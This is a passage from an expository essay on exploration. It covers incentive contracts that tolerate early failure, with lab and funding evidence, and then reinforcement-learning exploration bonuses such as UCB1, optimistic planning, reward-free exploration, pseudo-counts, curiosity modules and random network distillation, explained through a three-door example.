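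The principal must also commit in advance to the pay for both periods. If he could set pay for only one period at a time, a reward for early success would lead the manager to go to Mountain 1, and a reward for early failure would lead him to stay at home. The effort costs in the gold game don't meet Manso's condition for using one-period contracts, so no series of them would get the manager to explore.

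### What the principal must already know

Manso's principal knows the odds of both methods, how much effort each takes, and that the manager has no other options. A rough idea of these is sometimes enough. If the principal pays a tenth of the second period's gold, a manager who cares only about his average gain will explore whenever q is above 1/6. But exploration increases the expected total only when q is above 1/3, so between these values the manager shows a mild form of the recklessness that Mises feared. At q = 0.2, he explores even though this lowers the expected total from 100 nuggets to 80, because he does not share the first period's loss.

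Ederer and Manso had 30 people play the game under different contracts and values of q. At q = 0.35, 24 of them started on Mountain 2 under the delayed contract, which counted only the second period's gold towards their pay, compared with 9 under the ordinary contract, which counted all of it. The principal's expected profit was 91.23 under the delayed contract and 87.23 under the ordinary one. At q = 0.05, where exploration is a waste, the delayed contract earned him 59.47 and the ordinary one 75.53. Most of the loss came from the 17 people who stayed at home in the first period. So a principal who used the delayed contract without knowing the odds could earn considerably less than one who used the ordinary contract.

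In the model, the principal and the manager also have the same estimate of q, whereas Hayek's problem starts when the manager knows more than the planner, or believes he does. Manso leaves for later research how a contract could attract creative people and keep out conventional ones and shirkers. This is close to the separation problem that Foster and Young found no fee could solve. Manso's manager also cannot sell options or place some other bet that looks like a discovery until it fails.

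### The lemonade stand

In their main experiment, Ederer and Manso had people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. Participants chose the stand's location and the lemonade's price, colour, and amounts of sugar and lemon. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe that had worked in the business district and said he had never tried another location. The best location was the school, but a participant who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other choices just to match the old profits, so early exploration was likely to look like failure.

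| Pay | People | Used other locations, periods 1–10 | At the school in the last period | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% | 102 |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | 96 |
| Half of the last ten periods' profits | 47 | 82% | 80% | 111 |

People on the fixed wage could also fail without losing money, but they had less reason to take care. They spent about 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 under the delayed contract, and kept poorer records of what they had tried. Tolerating failure seems to work better when a later reward gives people a reason to learn from it.

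People might also have taken the delayed contract as a hint that there was something to find. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both contracts and assigned each person one of them by the roll of a die. Of those who got the delayed contract, 69 per cent ended at the school, compared with 39 per cent of those who got half of all profits. A hint can therefore explain only a small part of the difference.

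Two more groups had the delayed contract but knew that the game would end after ten periods if their profits were too low. In one group, 45 per cent of people found the school. In the other, where anyone whose game ended early received 250 francs (the game's currency), 65 per cent did. When Ederer and Manso also counted the people whose game had ended early, the payment's benefit was no longer statistically significant, but the harm from the threat was still clear. That harm supports Hayek's point about managers who lose their posts after a loss.

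The design of these experiments favored the theory. Ederer and Manso knew that a better location existed and that ten periods were enough to find it, and their players could not pass off a lucky bet as a discovery. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, lists a replication of the three main pay schemes as ongoing.

### Scientists and bank branches

Research funding offers a test outside the laboratory. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso's *Incentives and Creativity* (2009) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The public grants had short review cycles and fixed deliverables, and were hard to renew after a project failed. The charity gave its scientists more time and was more forgiving of early failure. According to a blog post about the study,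 the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), the researchers followed the work of 73 life scientists who received the charity's support in 1993, 1994 or 1995 through 2006.

The charity chooses scientists who are already doing well, so simply comparing them with other scientists would overstate the effect of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to publicly funded scientists whose records resembled those of the charity's scientists, and compared how each group's output changed over time. The charity's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and the direction of their research suggested they were exploring new lines of work.

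Matching scientists on past records cannot rule out that the charity's selectors saw promise the records did not show. The comparison also can't separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effects of other differences between the two funders. It is still good evidence that patient funding can work for people of proven ability. Although the charity did not have to pick the right experiments in advance, it had to pick the right scientists, and Hayek doubted that a planner could pick the right managers.

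A promise to tolerate failure can also be ineffective because employees don't believe it. Manso describes how Bank of America used 25 of its branches to test new products and services, and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30 per cent. In the first year only 10 per cent of the tests failed. The team's leader explained that they would lose acceptance within the bank if too many tests failed. Executives considered raising the target to 40 per cent. A higher target might have encouraged bolder tests, but the team could also have met it by running bad ones. Manso's contract avoids this by rewarding failure but rewarding lasting success more.

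### How much of the planner's argument survives

A planner can set good terms for a familiar kind of experiment without predicting which venture will succeed. He can promise not to punish early failure and to pay well for later success. If he finances a hundred prospectors, he will also learn roughly how often a new mountain is rich, and can stop offering the contract if only one in twenty is. If Mises and Hayek meant that he must predict the winner first, they were wrong, but their argument is much stronger for ventures that Knight would have called truly uncertain. A planner who finances a single new kind of engine has no such record, and if he tolerates failure there, he pays reckless and careful inventors on the same terms.

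The three doors show how much a contract of this kind leaves to the manager. Suppose a planner gives a manager a thousand attempts and pays him a tenth of whatever he brings back in the last 500. If the manager suspects there is a prize behind Door A, he can spend the first 500 attempts learning the way through the corridor, and his failures there won't reduce his pay. He gains nothing by watching the static, and he has good reason to avoid the severe hatch, which would probably end his chance of being paid. The planner does not need to know which door is best, only that 500 attempts are enough to find out. But the contract doesn't specify where to look, so the manager has to work out for himself that the corridor is worth exploring.

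## The view that uncertainty alone is enough

The simplest rule for deciding what a learning agent should explore depends only on how well the agent has tested each option. Researchers call this rule optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent assumes every option is as good as the evidence so far allows, then chooses the best one on that assumption.

If the option is that good, the agent collects a high reward. If it isn't, the agent gets less than it expected, lowers its estimate, and eventually tries something else. In *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, Strehl and Littman (2008) explain this with confidence intervals, ranges that very probably contain each option's true average reward. The agent picks the option whose range reaches highest. If that range is narrow, the option must be close to the best, because no other range reaches higher.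 If it is wide, the agent learns something by trying the option. The agent therefore gains either reward or information from every choice, and the designer never has to predict which option will give a high reward.

### Deriving the bonus

In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) turned this idea into a rule with an exact bonus. Their agent faces several slot machines, or arms, each paying a random reward between 0 and 1 with an unknown average. They start from Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that after n pulls of an arm, the probability that its observed average is at least c below its true average is at most e^(−2nc²).

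The designer decides how small this probability should be and works back to c. Auer and colleagues chose t^(−4), where t is the total number of pulls so far, so the risk of error shrinks as experience grows. Setting e^(−2nc²) equal to t^(−4) gives 2nc² = 4 ln t, and so c = √(2 ln t / n). Their rule, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), pulls each arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest score:

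score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n).

Suppose the agent has pulled the first arm 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and the second arm 4 times, with an average of 0.4. The bonuses are about 0.305 and 1.52, so the scores are about 0.905 and 1.92, and the agent pulls the second arm. No arm can average 1.92, but four pulls are too few to rule out even the highest possible average. If the second arm's average stays at 0.4, the agent pulls it 34 times in a row before the first arm has the higher score. After that, it returns to the second arm less and less often.

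An agent using UCB1 pulls a worse arm only if the best arm's average is misleadingly low, the worse arm's average is misleadingly high, or the agent hasn't pulled the worse arm often enough for that arm's bonus to fall below half the gap between the two true averages. By Hoeffding's inequality, the first two cases are so rare that they account for only a few pulls in total. The third stops applying after 8 ln t / Δ² pulls of the worse arm, where t is the total number of pulls so far and Δ is the gap. With a gap of 0.2, the agent pulls the worse arm on average at most about 2,300 times in its first 100,000 pulls, and the next 100,000 pulls raise this limit by only about 140.

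Regret therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of pulls. Lai and Robbins had already proved that no rule can do better than logarithmic growth, so only the constant can be improved. An agent following UCB1 tries bad arms as well as good ones, but the reward it can lose on each bad arm is limited.

Auer and colleagues also analysed a rule that acts at random with probability ε, where ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t. This rule achieves logarithmic regret too, but the designer has to supply a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the second best, which is the kind of thing she doesn't know. In simulations on seven sets of arms, the random rule nearly always did best when tuned optimally, but usually got much worse when tuned badly. A version of UCB1 that also estimates how much each arm's rewards vary did about as well as the optimally tuned random rule in most cases, without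 such tuning, although Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it.

### Carrying the bonus back through the corridor

In the corridor behind Door A, the untried choice may be several rooms away, unlike in a row of slot machines. A bonus for trying it will affect what the agent does in the hall only if the agent can work out that the hall leads there.

Strehl and Littman's agent keeps a model of its environment. For each action a in each state s, it records the average reward, how often each next state followed, and the number of tries, n(s,a). It then calculates the action's value as

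Q(s,a) = average reward + γ × expected value of the best next action + β/√n(s,a).

The last term is the bonus. The value of the next action includes its own bonus, and so does the value of the action after that, so a bonus in a distant room raises the value of every action on the way to it. An action the agent has never tried gets the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), which is the return from earning a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ at 0.9, this is 10.

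Suppose the agent has tried both choices in each of the first six rooms but neither in the seventh, and has not yet received any reward. If we ignore the smaller bonuses on familiar actions, each choice in the seventh room is worth 10. The right choice in the sixth room leads there, so that choice is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. The right choice in the fifth room is worth 8.1, and so on back to the hall, where opening Door A is worth about 4.8. If the other doors look worse than that, the agent walks straight to the seventh room and tries something new. A Q-learning agent whose estimates all start at zero would have learned nothing from the same experience.

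Strehl and Littman prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy at any moment is either close to the best or likely to lead to some action it has not yet tried enough. Because each action needs only a limited number of tries, there is a limit on the number of steps on which the policy is clearly worse than the best, and that limit grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. They can't limit how late these steps happen, because an agent may take a very long time to reach some parts of its environment.

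### The regret bound

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a sharper result for tasks made up of separate attempts of a fixed length. Before each attempt, the agent works backwards from the last step to the first, adding a bonus to the value of every action, and then follows the policy that looks best. Their simpler bonus is 7HL/√n(s,a), where H is the number of steps in an attempt and L is a logarithmic factor. A more refined bonus takes account of how much the value of the next state varies. With this second bonus, over a long enough run and with high probability,

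regret ≤ √(HSAT), up to constant and logarithmic factors,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. Regret per step shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the agent needs four times as much experience to halve its average loss. To bring the average loss per step down to x, it needs about HSA/x² steps.

No method can improve on this bound in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the same procedure and finds that the refined bonus closes the gap between the algorithm's performance and the best possible performance.

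The guarantee takes effect slowly. If an attempt lasts eleven steps, the three-door example has 13 states, counting the end of an attempt as one, and at most three actions in each. Azar and colleagues' bound has its simple form only when T exceeds H³S³A, which here is about 8.8 million steps, or 800,000 attempts. An agent choosing at random would reach the prize in about 3,000 attempts. The bound is more useful for long corridors. Doubling a corridor's length multiplies this threshold by less than 64, but going from 20 rooms to 40 multiplies the random agent's expected number of attempts by about a million.

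The simpler bonus is also much too large for practical use in an example this small. If the designer allows a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, any action tried fewer than about 15,000 times still gets the highest possible value, so the values give the agent no basis for choosing among such actions. With a much smaller β the agent will find the prize sooner, but the proof no longer applies and the designer has to tune the weight by hand again.

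### Exploring before anyone names the task

The boldest version of this view drops the task reward entirely. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. In the first, the agent explores without any reward, and the designer cannot know which exploration is valuable because nobody has yet defined success. In the second, the agent receives any number of reward functions, possibly chosen to be as hard as possible, and must find a nearly optimal policy for each without taking another step in the environment.

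Their agent learns to reach each state at each step of an attempt when it might be there. For each of these goals, it uses an ordinary optimistic algorithm, with a reward of 1 for reaching the state at that step and 0 for everything else. The agent then runs many attempts, each with a policy picked at random from those it has learned, and records what happens. It uses these records to estimate where every action leads. When it is given a reward function, it plans with those estimates.

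Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues show that an agent can safely ignore these states. If even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million attempts, the rewards there hardly affect the value of any policy. For every other state, the agent's probability of reaching it and taking any given action there is at least 1/(2SAH) of the highest probability any policy could achieve.

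In a corridor of thirty rooms, this means the agent tries both choices in the last room within about 6,000 attempts. An agent that picked its door and every later choice at random would make a given choice there once in about 3.2 billion attempts.

Preparing for any task requires more exploration. Jin and colleagues prove that reward-free exploration needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² attempts in the worst case, where ε is the loss the designer will accept in the final policies. An agent that knows its reward function in advance needs only about SAH²/ε², so leaving the task open multiplies the number of attempts by about S, which is 13 in the three-door example and a million in an environment with a million states. The extra attempts are needed because the agent has to learn the probability of arriving in each of S possible next states, whereas an agent with one task can ignore differences that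 don't affect its reward.

Later work reduced the number of attempts needed, though not the dependence on S. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm by Ménard and colleagues that uses a bonus of 1/n instead of 1/√n and needs fewer attempts when episodes are long. The paper also describes a case that takes fewer attempts because the agent only has to prepare for N possible reward functions. The logarithm of N, which is about 7 for a thousand candidate tasks, then replaces the extra factor of S. So a designer who can list the tasks that might matter can save the agent a great deal of exploration, even if the list is very long.

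### What the designer must still know

These results come close to a bonus that can be designed without knowing in advance which exploration is good, but each requires the designer to supply a few facts.

The designer has to know how large the rewards can be. UCB1's bonus is designed for rewards between 0 and 1, and the hatch behind Door C can give a reward of 50, so she must divide all rewards by 50. The prize at the end of the corridor then becomes 0.02, and the average reward from a try at the mild hatch becomes 0.01. After 300 tries of a door, its bonus is still about 0.2, far more than the difference between those two rewards. If an agent that already knew the corridor used UCB1 to choose between the doors, it would pick Door A about 370 times in its first thousand attempts, Door C about 330 times and the worthless static about 300 times. Auer and colleagues' limit on tries at the hatch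 would not restrict the number of tries until the agent had made more than a million attempts. If the designer sets the range too low, the agent may instead give up on a rare, large prize after a few failures.

She also has to give the agent a way to recognise states it has visited, so that it can count its visits. If the program treats every pattern behind Door B as a separate state, each new pattern has a count of zero and the bonus never runs out. If it treats them all as "the screen", the bonus for watching shrinks as usual, but then the designer has already decided that the differences between the patterns don't matter. If she treated all ten rooms of the corridor as a single state, the agent could not learn that different rooms call for different choices. For observations that never repeat exactly, researchers have proposed pseudo-counts, which estimate how familiar an observation is.

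The agent must also be able to recover from mistakes. Azar and colleagues return it to the start after every attempt and assume that it knows how long an attempt lasts. Strehl and Littman don't use resets, but they compare the agent's policy at each step with the best policy from its current state. After a failure at the severe hatch, no policy can earn any reward, so their measure counts the agent as optimal from then on. Optimism makes such a failure more likely, because the agent values an untried hatch as highly as an untried corridor.

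In *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Discrete and Continuous Average Reward MDPs*, Qian, Fruit and colleagues study an agent that never restarts and is judged on its long-run average reward. They assume that the environment is weakly communicating, meaning roughly that the agent can always get back to any state that matters in the long run. They also assume a known upper bound on the span, which measures how much better it is to be in the best state than in the worst. The designer must therefore know that mistakes are reversible and roughly how much reward the worst one can lose.

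These are general facts about the environment, and none of them specifies where the agent can find reward. The designer can usually supply them for a board game or a simulated maze, but they are harder to get when the agent learns from camera images or acts in a factory.

### An orderly exhaustive search

The regret bound depends on the number of states, and lower-bound proofs show that this is unavoidable without further knowledge. In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) construct environments that are as uninformative as possible. The agent can wait in a starting state up to a time limit, then moves down a branching tree to one of many end points and takes an action there. It then lands either in a good state that gives reward or in a bad one that gives none. Every combination of moment, end point and action leads to the good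 state half the time, except for one that does so slightly more often.

Trying one combination gives no information about the others, so the agent in effect faces a slot machine with about H × S × A arms. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove that when the rules are the same at every step, every algorithm has a regret of at least about √(H²SAT) in some environment of this sort, where T now counts attempts. If T counts steps, the bound becomes √(HSAT), which matches Azar and colleagues' upper bound. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* gives a higher lower bound, H√(SAT), again with T counting steps, for environments whose rules may change from one step of an attempt to the next.

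A machine with thirty on/off switches has about a billion settings, and an agent that tried one a second would take 34 years to see them all. If only one setting pays a reward and the others give no hint of it, an optimistic agent will try them one by one, needing about half a billion tries on average. No other rule can do better. Optimism keeps the agent from repeating settings it has already ruled out, but doesn't help it choose among the rest.

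Suppose instead that each switch adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the positions of the others. The agent can then test one setting, flip each switch once, and find the best setting after 31 tries, but only if somebody tells it that the switches act separately. A more general version of this shortcut assumes that rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on d known features. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites an algorithm for this setting that explores without rewards in about d³H⁶/ε² attempts, regardless of the number of states. In a similar algorithm, from *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), the agent's uncertainty is itself the reward during exploration. But the designer still had to choose the features, which determine how much of what the agent learns in one state applies to others.

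Uncertainty alone is therefore enough when the agent can try everything, as it can in the small three-door example. In larger environments, an agent with a pure uncertainty bonus will find the best policy if mistakes are reversible, but it may need far more experience than anyone can give it.

### Optimism with neural networks

Modern agents usually estimate values with neural networks, which generalise from familiar states to similar ones. This removes the need to visit every state, but also makes it difficult to keep the estimates optimistic. In a table, the designer can give every untried action the maximum value, which stays unchanged until the agent tries that action. A network has no separate entries, so training that lowers its estimates for familiar states may also lower them for unfamiliar ones.

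Many designers add a bonus to the reward, but the agent then learns about the bonus only after earning it. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a bonus encourages the agent to return to surprising places but not to visit places for the first time. They prefer a value bonus, which the agent adds to its estimate of an action's value when choosing, as UCB1 does. Yasui (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Exploration Strategies for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested a range of methods in six small environments, each difficult to explore for a different reason. Bonuses added to values tended to work much better than bonuses added to rewards, though only one method did well in all six environments.

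Wahab and colleagues derive their bonus by having the agent learn a quantity whose correct value they already know. They create a network f with random weights that assigns an arbitrary number to every state and action. A second network learns these numbers from artificial rewards, without training on the numbers directly. The reward at each step is f for the current state and action minus γ times f for the next. When these rewards are discounted and added up, everything after the first term cancels, so the return from any starting state and action is exactly the value of f there. The difference between the second network's estimate and f therefore shows how much the network still has to learn about that state and action.

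The agent keeps an ensemble of several such pairs of networks and uses the largest error as its bonus. The error is usually large for an action the agent has never tried, because two random networks rarely give the same output. The second network also learns each value partly from its own estimate for the next state, so errors further along a path keep the bonus high at its start, roughly as planning did in the corridor.

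Wahab and colleagues first tested coverage in DeepSea, a grid version of the combination lock, with the task reward removed. In the largest grid, their agent visited all 1,275 states within 10,000 attempts, even with a single pair of networks. Two methods based on reward bonuses largely stopped finding new states after about 300. An agent that follows a randomly chosen value estimate in each attempt, an approach related to posterior sampling, covered the smaller grids but not the larger ones. When they trained the second network directly on f, their method also failed to cover the largest grid, which suggests that carrying errors back along the path improves coverage.

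With the task reward restored, the method learned fastest in all four classic test problems, including DeepSea. After 25 million steps on each of six Atari video games, it had done better than the random-estimate agent in every game, but one of the reward-bonus methods was slightly ahead of it in *Pitfall* and the other in *Breakout*. No method did well in *Private Eye*, where rewards are hard to find. Each result is an average of only three runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

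The method also lacks the guarantees that made the original argument strong. Wahab and colleagues avoid calling their bonus a confidence bound because they can't show it is one. They prove that the agent's first estimates will be optimistic with high probability, but only if the designer makes the bonus large enough relative to the highest value she wants the agent to consider possible. She therefore again needs to know the scale of the rewards. The bonuses always shrank to zero in their experiments, but the researchers know of no theory that guarantees this while the agent's policy is still changing.

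## The view that curiosity can be defined in general

A robot's camera almost never records the same image twice, so a bonus based on visit counts is about equally high nearly everywhere and doesn't guide the robot. Researchers on artificial curiosity instead base the bonus on how well the agent predicts what it will see. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewards of this kind in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed them for robots.

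On this view, what is worth exploring depends on the state of the learner, not on the task. The learner gains nothing from experiences it can already predict or will never learn to predict. It should seek experiences it is getting better at predicting. A program can measure this improvement without knowing where any reward is.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of a three-year-old on a playground. College and a job are too far away to reinforce anything she does, yet she keeps herself busy and picks up skills she may need later, without anyone having to know what job she will have. The argument assumes that what an agent can learn about its environment will tend to be useful for whatever task comes later. Supporters of the argument also have to turn curiosity into a number, and their formulas lead to quite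 different behaviour at the three doors.

### Counting with a density model

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, kept the idea of counting but replaced the table of counts with a density model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible observation on the basis of those it has seen. Let ρ be the probability it assigns to an image, and ρ′ the probability it would assign after seeing the same image once more. If the model worked by counting, ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the number of times the image has appeared and n is the total number of images. Solving these two equations gives the pseudo-count:

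N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If one more viewing raises the model's probability for an image from 0.02 to 0.03, the image's pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97/0.01, or 1.94, which is equivalent to about two viewings. In their experiments, Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 when the pseudo-count is zero and about 0.036 for this image. Because the model generalises, an image that resembles familiar ones can have a pseudo-count above zero the first time it appears.

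They checked the method on *Freeway*, a video game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent alternated between waiting and walking, for 250,000 frames each. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was close to zero at the first crossing, then grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings, even though the cars were in different positions each time. The pseudo-count was only a fraction of the real number, so the size of the bonus still depends on the model.

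In the three-door example, the new rooms in the corridor and the mild hatch both earn a bonus that shrinks with each visit. The bonus for watching static depends on the density model. If the model stores whole images, every new pattern earns the full bonus, as it would with an ordinary count. A model that treats each pixel separately soon estimates that every pixel is black half the time. With a hundred pixels, the pseudo-count of a new pattern is about 100 after 10,000 screens, and the bonus has fallen to 0.005. The designer therefore still decides which differences between images count as new, by choosing a model instead of listing states.

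*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the simple pixel model with a neural network. According to the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), pseudo-counts are hard to approximate in practice, because they need a powerful density model that updates after every observation and always assigns an image a higher probability when it appears again. Some later methods count in a smaller space of learned features.

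### Prediction error in learned features

Schmidhuber's original formula rewarded the prediction error itself, measured as the distance between the predicted observation and the real one. If the observations are images, an agent watching leaves move in a breeze will never predict the position of each leaf, so it stays curious about the leaves even though they don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues, who give this example, wanted the agent to predict only things it can control or that can affect it.

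Their method, the intrinsic curiosity module, works like this:

1. An encoder network turns the current and the next observation into two lists of numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′), called features.
2. An inverse model guesses from the two lists which action the agent took. Training adjusts both networks to improve the guess.
3. A forward model predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action.
4. The bonus is (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖², where η sets its scale.

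The leaves don't help the inverse model predict the action, so training doesn't push the encoder to include them in the features. The same is true of the static behind Door B, as long as it changes regardless of what the agent does. In the corridor, the forward model makes large errors until the agent has tried each choice, and then the bonus disappears. At the hatch, some error remains if the features distinguish a win from a loss, because the outcome is random.

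Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the method's features may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. They say good features should be compact, contain everything important and stay stable during training, but none of the four kinds they compared clearly had all three properties. So even with a general definition of curiosity, the designer still has to choose what the agent should be curious about.

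### The noisy television

Prediction error has a more serious weakness, which Schmidhuber already had to address in his early work. When outcomes are random, even a perfect model makes errors. Burda and colleagues describe what happens when the bonus is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. With a perfect model, the average bonus equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its randomness. A fair coin flip gives 1 bit each time, and a screen of a hundred random black-and-white pixels gives 100 bits. The agent therefore learns to seek the most random thing it can find, and the reward for doing so never fades.

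Burda and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An agent trained on the task reward alone never reached the goal, while an agent with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

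The television drastically slowed learning, both with a fixed random network as the encoder and with features from an inverse model, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The inverse-model features would probably have left out a television that the agent could not control. But with a remote control, a new picture shows that the agent has just pressed the button, so the features have to include something about the picture, which the forward model cannot predict.

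The researchers built this trap on purpose, after seeing no sign of it in their experiments with games, and averaged only a few runs, so their result shows that the trap exists but not how common it is. Later that year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reported the trap in an ordinary video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The version of the game used in that paper sometimes repeated the player's last action at random. An agent near the boundary between two rooms could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so an agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between them.

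### Random network distillation

The second paper lists four causes of prediction error. The model may have seen too few similar examples, chance may decide the outcome, the model may lack information or capacity, or training may fail to find the best model. Only a lack of examples is a good reason to explore. Burda and colleagues therefore gave the agent a prediction problem whose answer does not depend on chance.

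A target network with fixed random weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). A predictor network trains on the observations the agent encounters, learning to produce the same list. The bonus is the remaining error,

‖predictor(x) − f(x)‖².

The numbers are arbitrary, but the same image always produces the same list, so the prediction problem has no randomness. The error tends to be large for images unlike those the predictor has trained on. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on pictures of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new pictures of that digit. A perfect training method could copy the target network exactly and make the bonus zero everywhere, but ordinary training did not do this.

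At Door A, each room gives a bonus until it becomes familiar. At the hatch, a win stays rare for a long time, so it keeps giving a high bonus. Static is less of a problem than under plain prediction error, because the predictor can improve on patterns that resemble each other. But each pattern is a new input, so the bonus fades only as fast as the predictor learns to generalise. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a harder case, a television that shows an endless series of new images. It could trap even an agent that ignores random switching between a few familiar pictures.

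The method also affects how an agent treats danger. Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped in and out between laser gates. They suggest that dangerous situations remain novel because the agent seldom manages to get into them. They also had the agent count the curiosity rewards it could earn after a game ended, because a human player who dies can start again and loses only the time it takes to replay the familiar beginning. That reasoning applies to the mild hatch but not to the severe one, after which the agent cannot start again.

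Another reason the *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* gives for hiding the end of the game from the agent is that it reveals too much about the task. In some games, such as *Breakout*, an artificial reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score, so a researcher testing pure curiosity has to hide the ending. But for an agent near the severe hatch, the most important thing it could know is that failure is final.

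*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports two other drawbacks of the method. The designer has to initialise the random network properly, and the bonus eventually disappears as the predictor generalises, possibly before the agent has explored enough. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) refines the method by drawing the targets from a normal distribution, to make the bonus more consistent and to make it possible to analyse mathematically how it shrinks. The analysis assumes that the targets for different states are independent, but the paper notes that this may not hold because a neural network gives similar outputs for similar states.

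Other designers rewarded the agent for large differences between one state and the next, multiplied by a factor that shrinks each time the agent revisits a state during the same attempt. In *Rethinking Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Effective Metric-Based Exploration Bonus*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) removed this factor from two such methods, and their success rate on a set of grid puzzles fell from 93 per cent to zero. The factor has no effect for a household robot because its camera images are all different. Wang and colleagues replaced it with the disagreement among several models that predict the task reward.

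### Rewarding only what the agent can still learn

Supporters of general curiosity respond to the noisy television problem by rewarding improvement instead of error. Learning progress, the signal that Oudeyer and Kaplan favoured, is the amount by which a new observation reduces the error on a given event. Static gives no progress on average, because the error does not fall. The first correct prediction in a corridor room gives a lot of progress, and later ones give none. The hatch gives a little while the agent's estimate of the odds is improving.

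Learning progress is harder to measure than error, because the agent has to evaluate the same prediction twice and random fluctuations can easily hide a small improvement. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes a tractable version that rewards cumulative improvement in prediction error. Its test environment is a grid of 900 cells, half of which show patterns that a model can learn, while the rest show 200 new random pixels on every visit. After an agent using one of Schmidhuber's 1991 signals had trained its model there for 35,000 steps, the model's average error on the learnable cells was still 7.11, about the same as the unavoidable error of 7.07 on the random cells.

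Information gain measures how much the agent has learned about its environment as a whole. The agent has a probability for each way the environment might work, and the entropy of these probabilities measures its uncertainty. Information gain is the entropy before an observation minus the entropy after it. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Houthooft and colleagues were the first to use information gain as an exploration bonus, in 2016. Their method used a neural network that represents uncertainty about its weights. The agent could calculate the bonus only after acting, which made planning ahead hard.

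An agent can calculate the expected gain in advance by comparing the models it still considers plausible:

expected information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

In the first room of the corridor, one model may assign a probability of 1 to the left-hand choice being right, and another may assign it a probability of 0. Each prediction has an entropy of zero, but their average is an even chance, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the expected gain is 1 bit. For a pixel of static, both models predict an even chance, so the average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, and the expected gain is zero.

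In practice, designers train an ensemble of perhaps a few neural networks and treat them as the plausible models. The expected information gain then measures how much the networks disagree. A simpler disagreement bonus is the variance of the networks' predictions, which is the average squared distance between each prediction and the mean.

Empowerment measures control instead of knowledge. It is the amount of information that the agent's action carries about the next state. If two actions lead to different states, empowerment is 1 bit, and if the agent's action makes no difference, it is zero.

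The table gives surprisal, expected information gain and empowerment at the three doors, in bits. The values are for a screen with a hundred black-and-white pixels and an agent that starts out knowing nothing. Each choice in a room is equally likely to be right, and any probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible for each pixel and for a win at the mild hatch.

| | Surprisal, first time | Surprisal, after 1,000 times | Information gain, first time | Information gain, after 1,000 times | Empowerment |
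|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room of the corridor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One screen of static | 100 | 100 | 28 | 0.07 | 0 |
| One try at the mild hatch | 1 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.0007 | 0 |

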